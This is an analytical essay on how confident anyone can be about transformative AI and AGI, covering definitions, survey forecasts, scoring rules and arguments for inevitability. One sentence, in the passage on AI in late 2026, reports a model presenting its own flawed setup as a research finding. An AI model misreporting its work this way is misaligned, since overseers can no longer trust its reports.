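# How certain can anyone be about transformative AI? Confident predictions and their critics

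## What is claimed when someone says that transformative AI is certain?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, predictions about it have spread from a small group of specialists into politics, finance and ordinary conversation. Some people are sure it will arrive within a few years and bring abundance or catastrophe, while others are just as sure that nothing like this will happen.

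A remark such as "AI is going to change everything" can contain up to five claims: that advanced AI is possible, that someone will build it some day, that it will arrive by a certain date, that it will transform society, and that the result will be disastrous or good. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person may reasonably be almost sure of the first while having very little idea about the last.

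### What the terms mean

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of "transformative AI" on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The first is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is more detailed, and a system can meet it in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages in 2016. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive the transition itself. A system that was excellent at designing experiments but poor at much else might therefore qualify.

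Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, regardless of its effect on the world. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight targets that forecasters may have in mind, including transformative AI. Language models drafted this review for the policy research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter by performance on most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires a system to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another divides intelligence into ten domains and gives systems a percentage score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

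The choice can move a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the effects of question wording.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) presents AGI as a contested concept that further evidence about capabilities will not settle. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, others largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. A similar disagreement arose in September 2026. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live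 Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Greg Kamradt, who heads the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra's result on the foundation's puzzle benchmark meaningful progress but said that it did not prove AGI. Astra had scored 99.9% with special software around the model and 62.7% with the standard version. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. Two months after Astra's launch, Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, took AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there.

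The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks the term "AGI" is useful despite its vague boundary. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for entering the cloud, although once they are inside, they can't say exactly when they entered. The comparison supports using the term to plan from a distance, but it also suggests that a forecast of AGI within two or three years means little without a definition.

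### How confidence changes from claim to claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) in April and May of that year. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

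The experts were much less sure of the date. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting these figures without that assumption overstates the panel's confidence. Someone who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

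To ask about AI's effect on society, the Institute used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. For 2040, experts on average gave a 35% probability to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 24% to level 9 (a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture) and 11% to level 10, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 are the nearest equivalent of transformative AI, and their combined probability is 35%, compared with 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second derives from medians, but it makes sense for the first to be higher, since AI could transform society without outperforming professionals in every office occupation.

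Whether the change would be welcome is a separate question. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. This figure is a share of people, not the probability that any of them assigned to a good outcome. Among the public the share was 42%, although the public also expected AI to matter less than the experts did.

The first three claims get stronger in order. Anything that arrives by 2040 arrives some day, and anything that arrives some day is possible, so a consistent person cannot be more confident in a later claim than in an earlier one. Whether the claim about society could be false depends on the term used. "Transformative AI will transform society" is true by definition, but "AGI will transform society" is a prediction that could fail. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability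 from its deployment in products, and both from measurable change in the economy or in security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so that delay may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right.

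### Inevitability and high credence

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who says that advanced AI is inevitable may mean only that their credence is very high. Taken literally, "inevitable" makes the stronger claim that advanced AI will come whatever people choose.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, distinguishes between expecting superintelligence and calling it inevitable. According to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field. He also called the view that superintelligence is inevitable and only safety remains to be solved "lazy thinking".

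An example shows that this position is consistent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that governments will agree to halt development. The forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving this century with a halt and a 98% chance without one. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 94%. The forecaster is very sure that advanced AI is coming but also believes that people could prevent it. To claim that it is inevitable, the forecaster would have to put the probability close to 100% even with a halt. Conversely, someone may think advanced AI is inevitable but have no idea in which century it will come.

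### Calibration and dates

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they give an 80% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. This is hard to check when forecasts are made in words instead of numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Almost certainly" could mean 90% or 99%, and a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong ten times as often at 90% as at 99%.

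A single date can also mislead, because a forecaster's beliefs usually cover many years. It may be the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the year with even odds of an earlier or a later arrival. Ord's essay for Forethought illustrates the difference with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so reporting that year alone would misrepresent his view. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution has a long tail, since AI cannot arrive much sooner than now but could arrive much later.

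Public statements rarely come with this much detail. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, then changed his estimate to around 2030 the following May and later to 2028 or 2029. Without a probability, nobody can tell whether 2028 is the year he considers most likely, the year by which he thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving, or an early possibility that he thinks governments should prepare for.

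### Scoring a forecast

Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives an event. The Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Lower is better for both scores.

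If a kind of event happens 80% of the time, someone who always gives it a 99% probability has an expected log loss of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61, or about 0.93. For someone who always says 80%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50.

| Stated probability | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it does not | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.250 |
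| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.200 |

Under both rules, forecasters score best on average by stating the true frequency, which is why statisticians call such rules proper. But the log score punishes overconfidence more. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 99% does better than 50% if the event happens more than about 75% of the time, and a forecast of 100% scores hardly worse than 99%. Under the log score, 99% does worse than 50% unless the event happens more than about 85% of the time, and a single failure after a forecast of 100% brings an infinite penalty. Which rule suits AI forecasts better depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

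The table is based on a long run of similar events with a known frequency, but AGI can arrive only once. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to AGI by 2035, on an agreed definition, and another gives 60%. If AGI arrives by then, their log losses are 0.01 and 0.51. If it doesn't, they are 4.61 and 0.92. AGI's failure to arrive would favor the second forecast by a factor of 40, while its arrival would favor the first by a factor of only 1.65. But neither result could show that 60% was the correct figure, because every credence except 0 and 1 is compatible with both. One hit also couldn't show that the first forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as how long a software task a model will complete by the end of the year, but Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short-term questions may not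 carry over to unprecedented events.

### AI in late 2026

The strongest models now write and run software, do research online and operate ordinary computer programs, and A News reported that an Anthropic researcher used one to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. Mollick describes in One Useful Thing how Anthropic's Fable 5.2, given one prompt, turned a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. Models do less well on open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, by the standards its employees face. The best models met 65% of the criteria, and a manager would have sent back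 every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that the next generation also fell short of the employee standard. Measured effects on the whole economy remain small. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas) saw signs of gains from AI in revised US data in March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that rests mostly on analysis from June, attributes the recent rise in productivity growth largely to causes older than generative AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock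 market boom, and describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

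## Is the arrival of advanced AI inevitable?

People who think advanced AI is inevitable rely on four main arguments. The first is that the brain is a physical system, so intelligence can exist in physical systems. The second is that machines able to design better machines will soon surpass people. The third is that progress follows a law of acceleration, and the fourth is that competition guarantees somebody will build advanced AI. Each argument includes a step from "possible" to "will", or from "eventually" to "soon", and that step usually has the least evidence.

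### Brains as proof of possibility

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument from the brain in this form:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is something that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war or a ban.

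The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the first premise because he holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes. John Searle objects that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that acts with superhuman intelligence would change the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways that nobody can copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but does not regard the matter as settled.

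The argument moves from "possible" to "will" in its second premise. Chalmers supports this premise partly by saying that a computer can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. If so, emulation is possible, but that doesn't show that anyone could scan a brain in enough detail or afford the computer. For that he relies on the history of scientific progress in general, which isn't evidence about brains.

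Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges that this argument is weaker if evolution needed enormous luck. We can't infer from our own existence how much luck it needed, because we would find that intelligence had evolved however unlikely it was.

Today's AI systems are better evidence that advanced AI is possible than either argument. Engineers built them with machine learning, without emulating a brain. In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning among the possible routes to human-level AI. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

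### Superintelligence "absent defeaters"

Chalmers's main argument goes further. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
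4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive within centuries.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to adjust it to reliably produce geniuses. Programmers, by contrast, can usually improve a program or extend its training.

The third premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also design better machines. This leads to runaway growth only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place to challenge the argument. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than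 a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers thinks large gains are more plausible, but his evidence is mostly informal, such as the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person designs.

Massimo Pigliucci, who heard an earlier version as a talk, complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that "absent defeaters" amounted to "absent anything that may get in the way" and that Chalmers would not define his terms. The published paper answers much of this by defining the levels of AI and limiting defeaters to disasters, lack of resources, disinclination and active prevention. If the proportionality thesis is false, the argument fails, and appealing to defeaters cannot save it.

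But the restriction also means that the argument doesn't show advanced AI to be inevitable. Its conclusion would remain true even if every government banned AI next year and the bans held forever. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines decide against building more intelligent successors, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Replying to him, Prinz (2013) described superintelligence on this account as likely but "not quite inevitable". Repeating the conclusion without its qualifier leaves out the role of human choice. Hanson, an economist, objected instead that Chalmers's main prediction followed from extrapolating historical trends, so the added analysis had little value.

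### Laws of acceleration

People have long extrapolated such trends. The historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress, and in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) he observed that world output had roughly doubled every ten years since 1840. He inferred a law as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and wrote that, at that rate, every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied coal output by 1,024 over the twentieth century, but it grew less than tenfold.

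Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, tried a law of squares, in which each phase of history lasts the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025. The result also depends on the unit of time, since the square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. Adams did not take his figures entirely literally, and he began an earlier essay by saying that images are not arguments.

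Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied the idea to machine intelligence. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, progress would level off and the Singularity might never come.

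The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to deal with the levelling off. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and in later books, argues as follows:

1. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then reaching a plateau.
2. When one technology reaches its plateau, another takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential.
3. If progress stays exponential, machine intelligence will overtake and merge with human intelligence in the mid-2040s.
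4. Therefore, this will happen in the mid-2040s.

Coal's failure to keep doubling does not refute this, because oil and electricity could take over from it. But if the forecaster can switch to a new measure whenever a curve flattens, it is hard to say what would refute the law. The second premise assumes that such successions will continue because they have happened before, and the date in the third depends on how one measures progress and intelligence.

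Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, objects that the supposed exponential may be the early part of one large S-curve. Early data can't settle the dispute because the two curves are almost identical at first. The usual S-curve is *x* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, and it falls below the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)) by exactly the fraction *x*/*L*. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is therefore only 10%, and nobody measures the progress of civilisation precisely enough to detect it. Sceptics' forecasts can also be wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected a plateau at around 72%, whereas use in the United States is now about 92%. Forecasts from measured trends in AI itself cover shorter periods and have better data, but forecasters still need a reason to expect the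 trend to continue.

Advanced AI might be inevitable because of the nature of technology itself. Strong technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. Davis (2021) takes the opposite, social constructivist view that people make technologies to serve economic, political and personal ends. On that view, a smooth curve of progress reflects what people kept choosing to fund, and it may bend if they choose differently. The best case for inevitability therefore has to explain why people will keep making the same choices.

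### Competition

Vinge's answer in 1993 was competition. Even if every government feared superhuman machines, he argued, laws against them would only ensure that someone else got them first. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Advanced AI is possible and would give its owner a large economic or military advantage.
2. Several companies or countries could build it.
3. None of them can rely on the others to hold back.
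4. Therefore, at least one of them will build it.

The first premise relies on the argument about brains for its claim that advanced AI is possible. The argument as a whole gives no date for AI's arrival, but it does explain behaviour that a law of acceleration only assumes. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

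The case for inevitability is stronger if the potential builders act independently. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance per year of going ahead despite an informal understanding not to. The probability that at least one does so within 30 years is about 95%. If one agreement binds all ten and has a 1% chance per year of collapsing, the probability is 26%. A treaty with inspections or control over the supply of chips would move the world towards the second case.

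The advantage in the first premise can also disappear, because a government that expects to lose control of the system gains nothing by finishing first. It might then prefer restraint as long as others showed it too, and the problem would be whether they could trust each other. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to think similarly. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

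Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue from both competition and determinism. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies with no contact with each other also developed irrigation, currency and standing armies.

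Such cases show that no single inventor was necessary, but since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell, they leave open whether a society could have refrained. The sample also includes only things that people did invent, because inventions that never happened leave no patent filings. Drago's counterexample in *Technocalvinism* is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on children's toys but did not use for transport. He adds that AI's timing owed much to choices, including Google's decision to publish the design behind modern language models and the donations that founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

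People's choices can determine what form a technology takes, even when the technology would have arrived anyway. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says electric refrigerators beat gas ones because of the power industry's influence, but kitchens would have had refrigerators either way.

### Cases of restraint

The table gives cases that Barnett and colleagues discuss, with Drago's example of the wheel at the end.

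| Technology | Restraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Licensing and censorship by Catholic monarchies | Protestantism kept growing |
| Industrial machinery | British export ban, early 19th century | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Nuclear weapons | International efforts against proliferation | Many countries built and kept them |
| Nuclear power | Heavy regulation in the United States | It declined, and other fuels filled the gap |
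| Strong encryption | US controls in the 1990s | The controls collapsed within five years |
| Human cloning | Worldwide restraint | Nobody has developed it in the generation since it became feasible |
| Wheeled transport | No ban, but the Aztecs did not adopt it | It remained unused before the Spanish arrived |

Barnett and colleagues explain the pattern by the benefits each technology offers. They argue that restraint can hold if there are good substitutes, as with nuclear power, or if the benefits would take many decades to arrive, as with cloning. It fails when the advantage is quick and overwhelming, as they believe it is with AI. Drago objects that this is unfalsifiable, because a defender can say that any technology people gave up didn't offer a decisive advantage. The objection is fair to their account of past technologies but has less force against their claim about AI, since they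 have said in advance that AI's advantage is decisive, and a ban that held for generations would count against them.

The failures also involved technologies that are easy to copy and hide, such as loom designs and encryption software. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are much harder to hide, although anyone who steals a finished model can copy it as easily as other software. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel and give some support to both sides. Nine states have them and many others that could build them have not, so restraint has limited their spread. But restraint did not prevent their invention, and a single builder may be enough to bring about transformative AI.

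Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it before it could compete, and it became a cheap substitute for fossil fuels. He proposes doing the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. The renewable energy example is evidence that people can influence which technology comes first, but it offers little evidence on whether they can forgo one altogether.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide a more direct test. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical".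 Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and it introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, its rival Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

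A leading company therefore slowed down while a close competitor carried on, which the crudest version of the competition argument rules out. The monitoring is perhaps better evidence than the pauses, because it remains a burden on OpenAI for as long as it runs. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and were meant to make further training safer. They show that a company can act cautiously despite competition, but not that it would give up advanced AI or even accept a year's delay.

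OpenAI's leaders appear to want more room to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes the whole industry slows down, and OpenAI says it will press for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. If that is right, the third premise of the competition argument is true today, but people could build the institutions that are missing.

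The defenders' best reply is that restraint delays a technology but does not prevent it. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation may slow AI down but deny that humanity can forgo it. Their position seems strong over long periods because a single failure is enough to end a ban. If a ban has a constant 2% chance of failing each year, it is more likely than not to fail within 35 years, and the chance of failure within a century is 87%. But if the risk starts at 2% and halves every decade, as inspections improve and restraint becomes habitual, the chance that the ban ever fails is only about one in three. The reply is therefore convincing for bans whose yearly risk of failure does not decline. There is too little history to say whether an AI ban would be one of these, and restraint on cloning, the most encouraging case, has lasted only one generation.

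Even a successful reply would show only that advanced AI will arrive eventually, not that it will arrive soon. Present choices could still matter, because a delay of 30 years could change who builds advanced AI and how well they can control it.

### Is the dispute philosophical?

Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, think that technical knowledge cannot settle such arguments. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the change as inevitable. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also make long-range predictions but expect growth to slow. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher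 Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead.

A strong transformationalist claims to know the future, while most strong skeptics say that nobody does, so the two positions are not exact opposites. The scheme has no clear place for someone who is certain that AI will never amount to much, although Searle's arguments about biological minds come close to that view.

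Fisher and Severini also suspect that the weak transformationalists borrow ideas from the strong ones. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and only 31% of the people asked replied. The experts' answers may therefore have rested on the ideas he had rejected. This suspicion about the sample is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the respondents were thinking.

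According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree about three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Transformationalists need a favourable answer to all three. The strong form of their view requires absolute certainty about those answers, which Fisher and Severini liken to faith. They do not say the weaker form is wrong, and they want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate.

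Part of the thesis they set out in January 2025 now looks weaker. On the possibility of machine intelligence, they cited Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans. That was a technical prediction, and there is now strong evidence against it. In November 2026, as A News reported, an Anthropic researcher used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. Whether such a system deserves to be called intelligent is still a conceptual question. Bender (2026), for instance, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, and no proof or benchmark score could refute that claim.

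How far ahead forecasters look has also changed. Kurzweil plotted a curve from the Big Bang because he was predicting events decades away. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 needs only a few years of recent data, but Boden's doubts apply as much as ever to predictions about society in 2100.

Researchers can partly measure where innovation is heading. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. To keep innovation constant at that rate, the world would have to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year. AI that did research could provide that increase, and Kahn reports that OpenAI has given details of how AI already speeds up the company's own work. But in Epoch AI's tests, current models fell well short of its employees' standard on open-ended research. Better measurements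 of this kind could narrow the disagreement between the camps.

The thesis is strongest when applied to inevitability. No experiment on a model can show what governments will agree to in 2040 or how long a treaty will last. Evidence from 2026 can make someone much more confident that advanced AI is feasible and near, yet have almost no bearing on whether it is inevitable.

Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable creates the competition that is supposed to prove it. Companies and states convinced that AGI is coming rush to be first. The two argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. But its arrival would then still depend on people's choices, because those competitors could change their minds.

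## What must stand behind a probability about transformative AI?

Fisher and Severini put a heavy burden of argument on anyone who says that AI is certain to transform society. Someone who says only that it probably will has less to prove, but a probability of 60%, or even 1%, still needs support. That support can come from how often similar things have happened, a reliable model of how the event would come about, or the judgement of someone with a good forecasting record. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can draw a little on each of these, but critics doubt that forecasts of human extinction can draw on any of them.

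### The burden of proof

Many people react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying the idea is so wild that it needs very good arguments. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this was his first reaction too. Writing in 2021, he put the chance of AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He interprets the "too wild" reaction as a claim about prior probability, the probability someone gives a statement before looking at the detailed evidence. For example, there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any turn into Google, so a founder who expects hers to become the next Google has to explain what makes it different, even if she has a good pitch.

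The lowest prior Karnofsky considers applies to a bolder claim, that this is the most important century in history, which he thinks is 15% to 30% likely. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random pick. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. If humanity has a 10% chance of launching a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, the chance of it happening in any given century of that period is about 1 in 1,000. He accepts that his own figure is still about a hundred times higher and that he needs evidence to justify the difference.

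Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence needed:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a ratio of about 180. Ordinary observations often have much higher ratios. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a prior probability of about one in a million, yet someone who watches the tosses readily believes the result.

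The philosopher David Thorstad defends the opposing maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability. The maxim then follows from Bayes' rule, and Karnofsky could accept it. He and Thorstad disagree about which claims deserve a low prior. Thorstad disputes the runaway self-improvement that Good and Chalmers described, but grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. Anyone who quotes the maxim against AGI itself therefore needs a separate reason to give AGI a low prior.

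Economic growth might provide a basis for a probability about transformative AI. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the AI that Karnofsky describes might push that to 100% or more. He defends this possibility by pointing out that growth sped up over the longer run of history and that a model extrapolating this trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But Thorstad recalls a similar extrapolation that failed badly, a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Karnofsky warns against taking the growth projection literally and says that the steady growth of recent centuries makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. That is a large concession, because today's boldest forecasts concern those years.

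Confident denials need justification too. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. The claim that nobody can predict new science would not justify such a view, because if it were true, nobody could know that seven years is too short. It would instead support a wide spread of possible dates.

Karnofsky adds that some people will presumably live in the most important century, so we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably convince them that they don't. This is a good argument against refusing to look at the evidence. It doesn't show that a low prior is a mistake, because if people in every century assumed that theirs was ordinary, they would be right almost every time.

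Within a decade, the burden of proof seems to have shifted from people who expect advanced AI soon to people who don't. In an April 2025 essay reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Long Timelines to Advanced AI Have Changed My Mind*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be bold. Karnofsky's 2016 post for Open Philanthropy took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was more than 10%. Today a forecaster would need about as many words to defend a chance of less than 10%. Fashion may explain some of that change, so it helps to build a prior that doesn't rely on what seems normal at the time.

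### Building a prior from a base rate

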